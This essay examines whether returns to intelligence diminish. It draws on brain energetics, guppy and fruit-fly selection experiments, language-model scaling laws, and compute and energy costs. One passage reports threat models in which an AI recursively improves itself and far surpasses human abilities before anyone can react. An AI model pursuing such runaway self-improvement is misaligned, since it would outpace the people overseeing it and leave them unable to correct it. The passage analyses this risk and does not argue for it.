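# Diminishing returns to intelligence in human evolution and in artificial agents

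## What diminishing returns to intelligence means

Returns to intelligence diminish when each further increase in intelligence brings a smaller benefit than the last. The benefits might be food, safety and offspring for an animal, or completed work and influence for an artificial agent. Evolutionary biologists use the idea to explain why brains, which use a lot of energy, are as large as they are and no larger. Researchers who study advanced AI ask whether a machine much more intelligent than any person would also be much more powerful, and some of them look to human evolution for an answer.

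The evolutionary argument is that people owe their position on Earth largely to intelligence, so natural selection should have favoured more intelligent people for as long as extra intelligence led to more offspring. Human brains grew to about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and then stopped growing. The returns to intelligence must therefore have fallen, and if they fell for people they may fall for machines too, perhaps not far above the human level.

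The usual reply is that the halt was real but had a different cause. A larger brain needs more calories, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Software has neither problem in the same form, so if these constraints caused the halt in primates, it would be weak evidence about computers. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), which uses the biological record of general intelligence to draw inferences about artificial general intelligence, concedes that the analogy is imperfect because artificial systems differ from organisms in their substrate, in how they reproduce and in the energy they need.

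Bioethics has a more general version of this dispute. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) ask of any proposed human enhancement why we have not already evolved it. They accept three kinds of answer: the trade-offs may have changed since our ancestors were hunter-gatherers, evolution may have been unable to produce the trait, or the trait may promote things that people value but that do not increase reproduction. Applied to intelligence, each answer explains why it stopped increasing without assuming that a smarter person would have achieved little more. Anyone who infers diminishing returns from evolution needs a reason to reject all three.

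### Fitness, intelligence and marginal return

An organism's fitness is its expected contribution of offspring to later generations. Natural selection favors traits that benefit individuals and their genes, whether or not those traits benefit the species. This matters for intelligence because an individual can benefit from the cleverness of others without having a larger brain itself. Gershenson (2021), in *Intelligence as information processing*, notes that individuals can "offload" information processing to their group, and that their own abilities may then decline. A software agent here means an AI system that pursues tasks over many steps by using tools, and whose owner can copy its trained parameters. It has fitness only by analogy, measured by how many of its copies run and for how long.

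Intelligence is harder to define, and Gershenson notes that there is no single agreed definition. A workable one is the ability to learn and solve problems across many kinds of task. Brain size, test scores and benchmark scores (the results of AI systems on standard sets of problems) are imperfect proxies for it. Some definitions include success. Hochberg (2024), in *A Theory of Intelligences*, treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, an essay on how fast self-improving AI might grow, defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means steering events toward preferred outcomes in many domains while using few resources. These definitions have their uses, but they leave little room to ask whether more intelligence achieves much more, because they define intelligence by what it achieves.

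A marginal return is the extra benefit from one more unit of something while everything else stays fixed, so it can change when other things change. In Yudkowsky's example, an innovation that costs $1,000,000 and improves all of a company's processes by 1% is a terrible investment for a company worth $10,000,000 but a great one for a company a hundred times larger. Likewise, better neural circuitry and a bigger brain each make the other more valuable. The return on brain size can therefore fall while the circuitry stays the same and recover when the circuitry improves.

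Diminishing returns also differ from saturation, in which the total benefit approaches a fixed maximum. Returns can diminish while the total grows without limit, though the growth may be very slow. Two papers on the "singularity", the supposed runaway growth of machine intelligence, illustrate the difference. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) describes an AI system that improves itself for ever, each time by half as much as the time before, but never exceeds double its starting intelligence. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) cites the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, whose terms also shrink but whose sum eventually passes any number. The sum takes 12,367 terms to pass 10.

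### Four claims under one name

"Diminishing returns to intelligence" can mean that additional resources produce smaller gains in cognition, that additional cognition produces smaller gains in performance, that additional performance produces smaller gains in fitness, or that each further unit of cognition imposes a greater burden. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another.

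A brain's resources are tissue and energy, and a machine's are mostly computing power. Yudkowsky notes that each doubling of the computing power behind a fixed chess program adds only a constant amount to its search depth. A bottleneck, a step that limits the whole process however much the other steps improve, can have a similar effect. Yudkowsky imagines meals that each require a bun and a hot dog. A bun takes one unit of labour, the first hot dog also takes one, and every later hot dog takes one more than the one before. Nine meals then take 54 units, 45 of them for hot dogs. Even if buns took no labour, 54 units would not be enough for a tenth meal, because ten hot dogs alone take 55. One part of the brain that scales badly could hold back the rest in the same way.

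Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* describes a physical source of diminishing returns. Neurons communicate noisily, and adding more of them or speeding up their signals seems likely to run into physical limits soon. However, *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* argues that an animal may reach a more sophisticated cognitive solution by putting existing brain areas to new uses, without changing the brain's total energy budget.

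Whether more cognition improves performance depends on the task. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a hunter who already outwits the average deer gains nothing against deer from a better brain. In science, the problems may get harder faster than the problem-solvers improve. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, called this possibility the "complexity brake". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that improve AI systems, lists some limits that would apply even to an optimal reasoner. Such a reasoner would still have to run experiments to gain knowledge, could still lose a game in which the other side has the advantage, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems.

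Performance and fitness can also diverge. John von Neumann, whom many of his contemporaries thought the cleverest man alive, had one child. If the returns to human intelligence fell mainly because success at hard problems stopped producing more children, the finding would apply poorly to software, because the number of copies of a program depends on how many its operators are willing and able to run.

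Each additional unit of cognition can also place a greater burden on an organism. If a gram of brain tissue supplies less cognition than the gram before it, the next unit of cognition takes more grams, and the burden rises for that reason alone. But the burden can also rise when intelligence is as useful as before and every gram supplies as much cognition, because each gram makes birth more dangerous or because the calories to feed it come from poorer and more distant food.

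The first three claims concern successive links in a chain, and calculus states their relation compactly. Write R for resources, I for cognition, P for performance and W for fitness. The marginal fitness return on resources is a product of slopes:

dW/dR = (dW/dP) × (dP/dI) × (dI/dR)

If any of the slopes falls, the product falls too, unless another slope rises enough to offset it. Biological models use such chains, sometimes with fewer links. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, for instance, assumes that a larger brain can store and manage more adaptive knowledge, such as how to find food or avoid predators, and that this knowledge increases the number of offspring or lowers the chance of dying before reproducing. It also assumes that a larger brain in itself lowers fitness, because it needs more calories, makes birth harder, takes longer to develop and is harder to organise.

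The middle terms of the chain have no natural units, and Ord uses chess ratings to show the problem this causes. Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, which is defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, a lead of 800 means 100 to 1, and a lead of 1,200 means 1,000 to 1. Each extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, while the stronger player's expected score goes from about 91% to 99% to 99.9%. The same improvement therefore shows constant returns when measured by rating, increasing returns when measured by odds, and diminishing returns when measured by expected score.

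Much of this difficulty disappears when we combine the two steps, from resources to cognition and from cognition to performance. If a scale makes cognition rise more slowly with resources, it also makes performance rise correspondingly faster with cognition. Energy, arithmetic operations and offspring can all be measured in natural units, so the claim that each extra unit of energy adds less fitness has a definite meaning, but the claim that cognition itself shows diminishing returns depends on first choosing and justifying a scale for cognition.

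### Where selection stops

Let x be an amount of cognition, B(x) the fitness it adds and C(x) the fitness it takes away. Suppose that a mutation raises x slightly. For each unit of increase its carriers gain B′(x), the slope of the benefit curve, and lose C′(x), the slope of the cost curve. While the gain exceeds the loss, the carriers leave more descendants than their neighbours and the mutation tends to spread. As x climbs, the gain shrinks or the loss grows, until at some level x* the two are equal:

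B′(x*) = C′(x*)

Past x*, a further increase in intelligence would still bring some benefit, but it would do more harm than good, so selection works against it. Intelligence at x* may still be enormously valuable in total.

Evolutionary biologists ordinarily think about brains this way. *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search*, an experiment on male guppies, proposes that vertebrate brains vary so much in size because different ecologies produce different optima, each balancing the energy a brain uses against its cognitive benefits. Gershenson makes the same point about intelligence in general, which selection favours only within limits set by the resources it requires. Those limits depend on how useful more cognition would be. The framework is well established, but it does not yet fully explain the variation in brain size. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size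 and sexual traits in male guppies* calls the understanding of what generated that variation inconclusive after more than a century of research.

One weakness is the risk of circular reasoning. *How does variation in the environment and individual cognition explain the existence of consistent behavioural differences* infers that cognition must have some drawbacks because not all individuals or species respond optimally to their surroundings. This inference assumes that the necessary mutations arose and that selection had time to reach the optimum. A population still evolving towards x*, or one that lacked those mutations, would also fall short of the best response, even if cognition had no drawbacks. The paper also cites direct evidence that nerve tissue requires a lot of energy, so its case does not rest on this inference.

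Yudkowsky infers from the optimum condition that in a species near equilibrium, the marginal fitness return on energy should be about equal across organs. Cells power nearly everything they do with ATP, the molecule that carries metabolic energy, and an organism can use it in any organ. If one more unit of ATP would raise fitness more in the immune system than in the brain, mutations that diverted energy from the brain to the immune system would spread. This would lower the marginal return in the immune system and raise it in the brain until the two matched.

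Yudkowsky deduces this from how selection works and offers no measurements to support it. The deduction also holds only if energy is what limits growth. If the width of the pelvis stopped the brain from growing, the brain's marginal return on energy could still be higher than every other organ's, because redirecting energy to the brain would not widen the pelvis. Where the deduction does hold, the halt in brain growth is less striking. The brain uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy, but it stopped growing at the same marginal return on energy as the liver and the immune system. The halt therefore doesn't show that more intelligence would be worthless, just as the size of the immune system doesn't show that better immunity would be.

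### What a cut in costs does

The optimal level of intelligence can rise even if intelligence becomes no more useful. Suppose that x units of cognition raise fitness by 10 ln(1 + x), where ln is the natural logarithm, and that each unit also lowers fitness by 2. The marginal benefit is 10/(1 + x), which falls to 2 at x = 4, where selection stops favoring more cognition. If each unit instead lowers fitness by only 0.5, the marginal benefit does not fall to that level until x = 19, so the optimum is almost five times as high.

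Unlike the logarithm, a saturating benefit such as 10x/(1 + x) never exceeds 10, however large x becomes. Its marginal benefit is 10/(1 + x)². With a cost of 2 per unit of x, the optimum is x = 1.24, and the same fourfold cut in cost raises it only to 3.47. The table also shows the effect of cutting the cost to a hundredth of its original value.

| Cost per unit | Logarithmic curve: optimum x | Benefit | Total cost | Saturating curve: optimum x | Benefit | Total cost |
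|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16.1 | 8.0 | 1.24 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 30.0 | 9.5 | 3.47 | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.02 | 499 | 62.1 | 10.0 | 21.4 | 9.6 | 0.4 |

Both curves show diminishing returns throughout, but a hundredfold fall in cost nearly quadruples the benefit on the logarithmic curve and less than doubles it on the saturating one. Further cuts would keep raising the benefit on the logarithmic curve but would add almost nothing on the saturating one.

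Total resource use also rises on the logarithmic curve, even though each unit requires fewer resources, and falls on the saturating one. Yudkowsky illustrates both patterns with electric lighting. A household that already has as much light as it wants will spend less on lighting when bulbs become more efficient. If people still want more light, cheaper light can raise total spending, which economists call the Jevons paradox. Yudkowsky interprets the growth of hominid brains as an example of this paradox.

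An observer who sees only where selection stopped cannot tell which benefit and cost curves made it stop there. With a cost of 2 per unit, a saturating benefit of 50x/(1 + x) has its optimum at x = 4, as does the logarithmic benefit above. A benefit of 10x, which has no diminishing returns, also has its optimum at 4 if the total cost is 1.25x², so that each unit costs more than the last. If costs fall to a quarter in all three cases, the optimum moves to 9 on the saturating curve, where the benefit is only an eighth larger than before. It moves to 19 on the logarithmic curve, where the benefit nearly doubles, and to 16 on the straight line, where it quadruples. The stop at 4 shows only that marginal benefit equals marginal cost at that point, not how large either is or how the benefit would change beyond it.

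Bostrom and colleagues reason about living people in much the same way. A treatment that modestly increased brain growth before birth would probably have harmed hunter-gatherers, who were often short of food and had no caesarean sections. It might be beneficial now that calories are plentiful and surgeons can deliver babies with larger heads. The brain size that was best for hunter-gatherers therefore need not be best today, though how much the extra brain tissue would help is a separate question.

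For artificial agents, the size of that further benefit affects the risk of catastrophe. An AI system far more intelligent than people is a larger threat if its extra intelligence keeps giving it more power. Yudkowsky describes two possible worlds that differ in how much an AI gains from working to improve cognition. If it gains little, millions of artificial von Neumanns accomplish only logarithmically more than one, and may not be worth building. If it gains a lot, an AI can use each improvement to make the next and far surpass human abilities before anyone has time to react. Ord adds that rapid self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind it, and would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

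A wide gap in cognition between systems is most dangerous if it also produces a wide gap in their abilities. If the benefits of cognition levelled off early, the gap in abilities would narrow even while the gap in cognition kept growing. Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could well level off far below the limits of intelligence. But if it levelled off well above human performance, that would protect people very little.

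## The energy cost of brains and of computing

The human brain makes up roughly 2% of the body's mass but uses over 20% of its energy, according to *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies*. A kilogram of brain therefore uses about ten times as much energy as an average kilogram of the body. An adult at rest might burn 1,600 kilocalories a day, of which the brain would use about 320, or a steady 15 watts.

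The brain runs almost entirely on glucose and stores very little energy, as Longman, Stock and Wells explain in *A trade-off between cognitive and physical performance* (2017), so the blood has to supply it constantly. According to the "selfish brain hypothesis", the brain meets its own need for glucose before muscles and other organs do. People who go hungry for long periods lose weight, but their brains keep most of their mass.

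The brain uses a much larger share of the body's energy early in life than in adulthood. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues, 2014) estimates from brain scans that the brain uses about half of the body's resting energy at birth and about two-thirds at its peak in early childhood, when the rest of the body grows unusually slowly.

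If energy use rises in proportion to size, an adult brain 10% larger would need about 30 more kilocalories a day, the energy in a few bites of bread. A forager would have had to find that extra food every day, including in the weeks when food was scarcest. For a young child, the same enlargement could raise the body's resting energy needs by more than 6%.

### Did a smaller gut pay for a larger brain?

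Humans have far larger brains than chimpanzees but burn about the same amount of energy at rest per kilogram of body weight. *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis* (Aiello and Wheeler, 1995) proposed that as human ancestors evolved larger brains, a shrinking gut offset the extra energy use. The gut also uses a lot of energy and is unusually small in people. A small gut extracts enough energy only from rich, easily digested food, so the hypothesis links brain growth to a better diet, perhaps one with more meat.

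The evidence from other animals is mixed. Tsuboi and colleagues (2015) found that larger brains went with smaller guts among the cichlid fish of Lake Tanganyika, and Liao and colleagues (2016) found the same among frogs and toads. But in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011) compared 100 species of mammals and, after excluding body fat from body mass, found no trade-off between the size of the brain and that of the gut or any other organ that uses a lot of energy. Mammals with larger brains did tend to store less fat.

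The total energy budget can also change. *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history* (Pontzer et al., 2016) measured the total daily energy use of people and apes. After adjusting for body size, people used about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, which is more than the entire human brain uses. Human ancestors may therefore have fueled larger brains partly by obtaining and burning more food. The brain uses a lot of energy on any of these accounts, but the mammal data give little reason to think that the gut in particular limited its size.

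Longman and his co-authors looked for a trade-off between physical and mental performance within individuals over a few minutes. They asked 62 male student rowers to row as hard as they could on a machine for three minutes, to spend three minutes memorising words from a list of 75, and to do both at once, with a week between sessions. Doing both reduced average power from 390 to 340 watts and average recall from 29.1 to 26.3 words. The average rower lost 12.6% of his power and 9.7% of his recall, and Longman and his co-authors interpret the smaller mental loss as support for the selfish brain hypothesis.

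The experiment is weak evidence for that interpretation. The researchers did not measure how much glucose or oxygen reached the brain or the muscles, and they call the mechanism unclear. Reading a list while rowing as hard as possible divides a person's attention, which could reduce both scores without any shortage of fuel. The difference between the losses in power and recall was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043), and a percentage of watts is not obviously comparable with a percentage of words. Rowers who lost more power also tended to lose more recall. The opposite pattern would have been more likely if rowers had differed mainly in how they divided a fixed supply of fuel between brain and muscle.

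### Guppies with larger brains

Comparisons between species cannot establish whether a larger brain caused a smaller gut or whether both resulted from something else, such as diet. Breeding experiments provide better evidence of cause. In 2011 researchers in Sweden began to breed Trinidadian guppies for larger and smaller brains. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) reported in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy* that larger brains had both benefits and drawbacks.

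The researchers could weigh a guppy's brain only by killing the fish, so they let each pair produce at least two broods first. They then calculated how far each parent's brain weight was above or below the weight expected for its body length, and added the two parents' figures together. They founded a large-brained line from the offspring of the highest-scoring pairs and a small-brained line from the offspring of the lowest-scoring pairs. The team reported selecting the top and bottom 20% of pairs in some papers and 25% in others. They bred these lines in three separate populations of 75 pairs and never mated full siblings. Having three lines of each kind let them check whether a difference appeared repeatedly or only in one line, where it might be an accident of breeding.

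Relative to body size, the brains of the two kinds of fish differed by 9% after only two generations and by up to 14% after three, while body size stayed the same. By the fifth generation, the difference had reached 15.4%, and the number of neurons differed by 11.9%, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*.

The first cognitive test was numerical. The researchers put a card with two symbols at one end of a fish's tank and a card with four at the other, and always left food beside the same number. They later showed the cards without food and recorded which card the fish swam toward first. Large-brained females chose the number that had been paired with food more often than small-brained females did, but brain size made no detectable difference in males.

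The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that this result showed better cognition. They suggested that small-brained fish might not have eaten during training and so had no chance to learn, or that large-brained fish might have preferred four symbols to two. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013) that the fish received no food outside the trials, so all of them must have fed there. They had also tested untrained fish from the same lines and found no significant difference in preference. This reply answers the first objection well but the second less completely, because a small sample can miss a weak preference.

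Male guppies did better when the reward was a female instead of food. In *A larger brain confers a benefit*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) put 36 large- and small-brained males through a metre-long maze once a day for two weeks to reach a female. On the first day, the two groups' search times did not differ significantly. Over the last three days, large-brained males took 47 seconds on average and small-brained males took 86. The groups took similar times to leave the starting compartment, and earlier trials had found no difference in swimming speed, so learning is the most likely explanation.

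Survival among predators is a more direct test of fitness. In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015) put 800 guppies in each of six artificial streams and, after an acclimatisation period, added a pike cichlid, which hunts guppies in the wild. Some 13 weeks later, about 50% of the large-brained females were still alive, against 44% of the small-brained ones. There was no detectable difference among males, with 38% of the large-brained and 40% of the small-brained fish surviving. The researchers suggest that large-brained males lost any advantage because they are more colourful and easier to see. In *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies*, van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues (2015) found that large-brained females spent less time approaching a model predator to inspect it. This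 may explain their higher survival, since inspecting a predator is dangerous.

Larger brains did not help with everything. The seventh-generation females in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* faced a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching, and brain size did not predict how they learned. In a separate experiment, researchers bred lines of guppies that differed by about 10% in the volume of the telencephalon, the front part of the brain. *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals* reports that shoals with larger telencephalons turned away from a model predator sooner but did not choose the safe route more often. Most shoals already chose correctly, which left little room for improvement. *Relative telencephalon size does not affect collective motion in the guppy* reports no effect on how shoals move together.

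### What the larger brains cost

Large-brained male fish had guts 20% smaller than those of small-brained males, and large-brained females had guts 8% smaller. Large-brained fish also produced fewer offspring. The trade-off between brain and gut size described by the expensive-tissue hypothesis appeared within a few generations in fish that ate the same food.

A fish with a smaller gut could still feed a larger brain by eating more or by digesting its food better. Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, found no significant difference in either between large-brained and small-brained fish, though their test could easily have missed one. Large-brained females ate an average of 46.7 food pellets per meal, 25% more than the 37.4 eaten by small-brained females, but with only 12 tanks of fish the researchers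 could not distinguish this gap from chance.

Large-brained female guppies did grow more slowly during their first ten weeks, and at six weeks they were significantly smaller than small-brained females. Males showed no such effect, and after two years the large-brained and small-brained fish were the same size. The delay could still make young females less likely to survive in the wild, where survival depends heavily on size.

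*Large brains, short life* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm, 2019) compared the lifespans of large-brained and small-brained fish. The researchers kept each fish alone, with plenty of food and no predators, so that clever behaviour could do little to prolong its life. The small-brained fish lived 22% longer, an average of 1,274 days compared with 1,044 for the large-brained fish. The large-brained lines also had weaker innate immunity, the body's general first defence against infection.

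Large-brained males did not show some of the losses that the researchers expected. They were more colourful and had longer tails and genitals, and their testes were no smaller and their sperm counts no lower. This is evidence against the idea that every energy-demanding trait must shrink when the brain grows.

It is also uncertain how much of the damage was due to energy. When the lifespan study appeared, the team said it had not yet measured metabolic rate. The large-brained fish died younger even though they had plenty to eat. Genes that enlarge the brain may have other harmful effects that more food would not prevent. Aiello, whose hypothesis the gut result supports, told National Geographic that she was "a bit concerned" about extending the conclusion beyond guppies and wanted similar experiments on mammals (*Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*).

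The guppies nevertheless provide direct evidence of what happens when brains grow beyond the size natural selection produced. If the founding population's brains were near the optimal size, a larger brain should still have brought some benefit, but at least as much harm. The experiments found substantial benefits and harms. Large-brained fish learned some tasks faster and the females survived predators better, so a larger brain still brought benefits. None of the experiments combined the gains in survival and mating with the losses in fertility and lifespan to estimate how many descendants each kind of fish would leave in the wild.

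### The cost of learning in insects

The guppy breeders selected for brain size and then looked for changes in cognition, whereas Mery and Kawecki (2002) selected fruit flies for learning itself. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, they gave flies two fruit-flavoured jellies, one of which contained bitter quinine. Later they offered both jellies without quinine and bred from the eggs laid on the one that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which jelly had been bitter therefore left more offspring, and over 51 generations the populations evolved to learn better.

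Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, found that larvae from populations bred for better learning competed less well for food than larvae from control populations, even when they had nothing to learn. Mery and Kawecki (2004) then tested the effect of using this ability. They made flies from five of the high-learning lines relearn which food to avoid through twelve 48-hour cycles, while food was somewhat short. These flies laid fewer eggs than flies from the same lines that did not have to learn.

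Selection in the opposite direction gave matching results. *Learning ability and longevity* (2008) reports that flies selected for learning lived shorter lives, and that flies selected for long life learned almost 40% less well when young, though the deficit disappeared with age. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that flies that adapted to poor food over generations became worse at learning. Researchers found these trade-offs whichever trait they selected for, which makes accidents of breeding in one set of lines a less likely explanation. The poor-food result also fits the idea that learning competes with other functions for nutrients.

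The cost is not always large. *What are the costs of learning?* reports on parasitoid wasps, which lay their eggs in or on other insects. Wasps selected for fast learning lived as long as control wasps, carried as much fat and were as fertile. But their learning ability slowly declined once the researchers stopped selecting for it, which suggests a small cost that the other measurements did not detect. Lower survival may also be offset by more offspring. *The quick are the dead*, a study of pheasants, mentions male worms that became better at learning smells and survived less well, but sired more offspring.

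### What extra computing power buys

A software agent also uses energy, but developers usually count its calculations instead. Training compute is the number of calculations used to make a model, and inference compute is the number used each time it runs. Training is roughly comparable to growing a brain and inference to keeping it active, except that a model is trained only once, however many copies then run.

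For language models, researchers have measured how training compute reduces error. They express the error as a "loss", which is higher the worse a model predicts the next word or piece of a word in unfamiliar text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss L falls as a power of the training compute C:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Using ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. Reducing the loss by another 11% requires another tenfold increase in compute.

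No model can reduce the loss to zero, because what people write is partly unpredictable. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore fitted a formula with a floor:

L = 1.69 + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), D is the amount of training text, and A and B are constants. Training compute, C, is roughly proportional to N × D. If a developer splits each compute budget between N and D to minimize the loss, the part of the loss above 1.69 falls roughly as C^(−0.15), where 0.15 is approximately (0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28).

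Suppose a training run costing $1 million leaves the loss 0.4 above the floor. Halving this excess to 0.2 takes about 90 times as much compute, or $90 million at the same prices. Halving it again to 0.1 takes another factor of 90, or about $8 billion. The second increase in spending is about 90 times as large as the first but lowers the loss by only half as much.

This is a clear case of diminishing returns from resources to predictive accuracy. Usefulness may not diminish in the same way, because a small fall in loss can accompany a large change in the tasks a model can do. There is no comparable curve for brains to check this against. The guppy lines differ by about 15% in brain size, whereas Kaplan and colleagues fitted trends over several factors of ten.

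### Falling prices and growing budgets

The example above holds prices and methods fixed, but both have improved quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the price of running a model to reach a given score on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming had fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they attributed a factor of about three a year to more efficient algorithms.

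A price that falls by a factor of five to ten each year drops to a hundredth of its starting level in two to three years. The energy use of neurons shows no similar decline. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, compared six species of rodents and primates, including humans, and estimated that a neuron uses about the same amount of energy in all of them. Human ancestors could therefore have more neurons only by finding about as much energy for each additional one as for those they already had.

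Developers have spent more on training even as computing prices have fallen. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, which compounds to more than a thousandfold in eight years. They projected that the largest runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

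Total spending has thus risen while the price of a given capability has fallen, another case of the Jevons paradox. The rise is some evidence that buyers still wanted more machine intelligence and that its benefits had not levelled off, but investors pay for what they expect a model to earn, and they can be wrong.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that energy makes up 2–6% of the cost of developing the leading models they examined, far less than chips or staff. By contrast, energy is a large part of what the body must supply to maintain a brain.

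The supply of electricity can limit computing even when its price does not. *Energy and AI* (International Energy Agency, 2025) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected that they would use about 945 by 2030. Both figures include data centres that do no AI work. For comparison, eight billion human brains at 15 watts each use about 1,050 terawatt-hours a year.

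Power supply may slow the growth of training runs, because new power stations and transmission lines take years to build and a single run needs a great deal of power in one place or in a few well-connected ones. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Epoch AI (2024), which studies trends in AI, identified power and chip production as the tightest constraints. It judged, however, that a run with about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. With the exponent of 0.15, an increase of that size cuts the part of the loss above the floor by about three-quarters.

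### What a larger budget does not change

An animal's energy budget is nearly fixed over its lifetime. The animal can eat more when food is plentiful, but its gut can process only so much, and feeding takes time away from watching for predators and looking for mates. Evolution can enlarge the budget, as the comparison of people with apes suggests, but only over many generations.

A model's budget depends on what its users or owners will pay. If a more capable model earns more, its owner can rent more chips within weeks and start work on a larger data centre. The energy demands that may have stopped brains from growing therefore imply no particular limit for software. The scaling laws could still set a limit if the next gain required more money than it was worth to anyone, but that limit would change with the price of compute and the value of the work.

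At any moment, though, an operator has a limited number of chips. A chip that is training the next model cannot also run the current one for customers, just as glucose that a neuron burns cannot also fuel a muscle. An operator gets the most value from a fixed number of chips by dividing them so that one more chip would add the same value in each use. Yudkowsky expects natural selection to divide energy among organs in the same way.

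The same constraint applies to how long an agent should think. Suppose an operator has 1,000 units of inference compute a day. If a model solves 80% of its tasks with one unit each, it completes 800 tasks a day. If it uses ten units on each task and solves 95%, it completes only 95. On harder tasks, longer attempts can complete more. If the model solves 1% of tasks with one unit each and 30% with ten, it completes 10 tasks a day with the shorter attempts and 30 with the longer ones.

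## Communication within and between minds

Neurons contribute to cognition by exchanging signals, so a larger brain needs more wiring as well as more cells. If a brain doubles its number of neurons and each neuron still connects to the same fraction of the others, each neuron has twice as many connections and the whole brain has four times as many. The average connection also gets longer because it has to cross a larger brain.

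In real brains, each neuron connects to a smaller fraction of the others as the brain gets larger. Changizi (2001), in *Principles underlying mammalian neocortical scaling*, calculated that this fraction is inversely proportional to the cube root of the volume of grey matter, the tissue that contains the neurons' cell bodies. If a brain has eight times as much grey matter, the fraction is half as large. A signal can still get from one neuron to almost any other in about two steps.

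### Wiring, delay and energy

Even with this economy, wiring takes up a larger share of larger brains. White matter consists mainly of axons, the long fibres that carry neurons' signals to distant regions. Bush and Allman (2003), in *The Scaling of White Matter to Gray Matter in Cerebellum and Neocortex*, compared 45 species of mammals and found that white matter in the neocortex grows as the 1.28 power of grey matter. A tenfold increase in grey matter therefore comes with a 19-fold increase in white matter. In the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, the exponent was only 1.13.

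Zhang and Sejnowski (2000), in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*, described this disproportionate growth as a law for mammals in general. Later work confirmed that white matter expands but found that the rate differs between groups of animals. *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* rejects a universal law. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* reports that as the cortex gains neurons, the ratio of white to grey matter rises more slowly in primates than in rodents.

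Primates also pack their neurons more tightly than rodents do. According to Scientific American, an owl monkey has twice the brain mass of a marmoset and about twice as many neurons, whereas doubling the mass of a rodent brain adds only 60% more neurons. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a 45-kilogram brain.

Longer axons also delay signals unless they are thicker. The thinnest axons carry signals at less than a metre per second, while thick axons insulated with myelin can reach about 100 metres per second. *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* explains that axons do not seem to thicken in proportion as brains grow, so long-distance signals take longer in larger brains. *Time Is of the Essence* (Ringo, Doty and colleagues, 1994) estimated that a signal takes more than 25 milliseconds to cross between the hemispheres of a human brain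 along an average fibre. A calculation that needed ten such crossings in sequence would take at least a quarter of a second.

Doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses but makes its signals only about 40% faster, Scientific American reports. Doubling the speed therefore takes about four times the width and energy, and sixteen times the cross-section. In axons with myelin, speed rises roughly in proportion to width, but doubling the speed still takes four times the cross-section. If the bundle of axons between the hemispheres grew enough to keep both the number of connections and the crossing time constant, it would push the hemispheres so far apart that the brain would gain nothing.

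Making axons thinner would save space, but the thinnest are already near a physical limit. An axon fires when protein channels in its membrane open, and heat alone can open one at random. Below a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres, an axon has so few channels that a single random opening can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

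Signalling also uses most of the cortex's energy, four-fifths of it in people according to Scientific American. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, compare communication with computation alone. Their ratio would give communication 97% of the energy if these were the cortex's only uses of energy. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of all the energy the cortex uses, including what it needs to keep its cells alive, and the second depends on where one draws the line between computation and communication.

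### How brains economise on wiring

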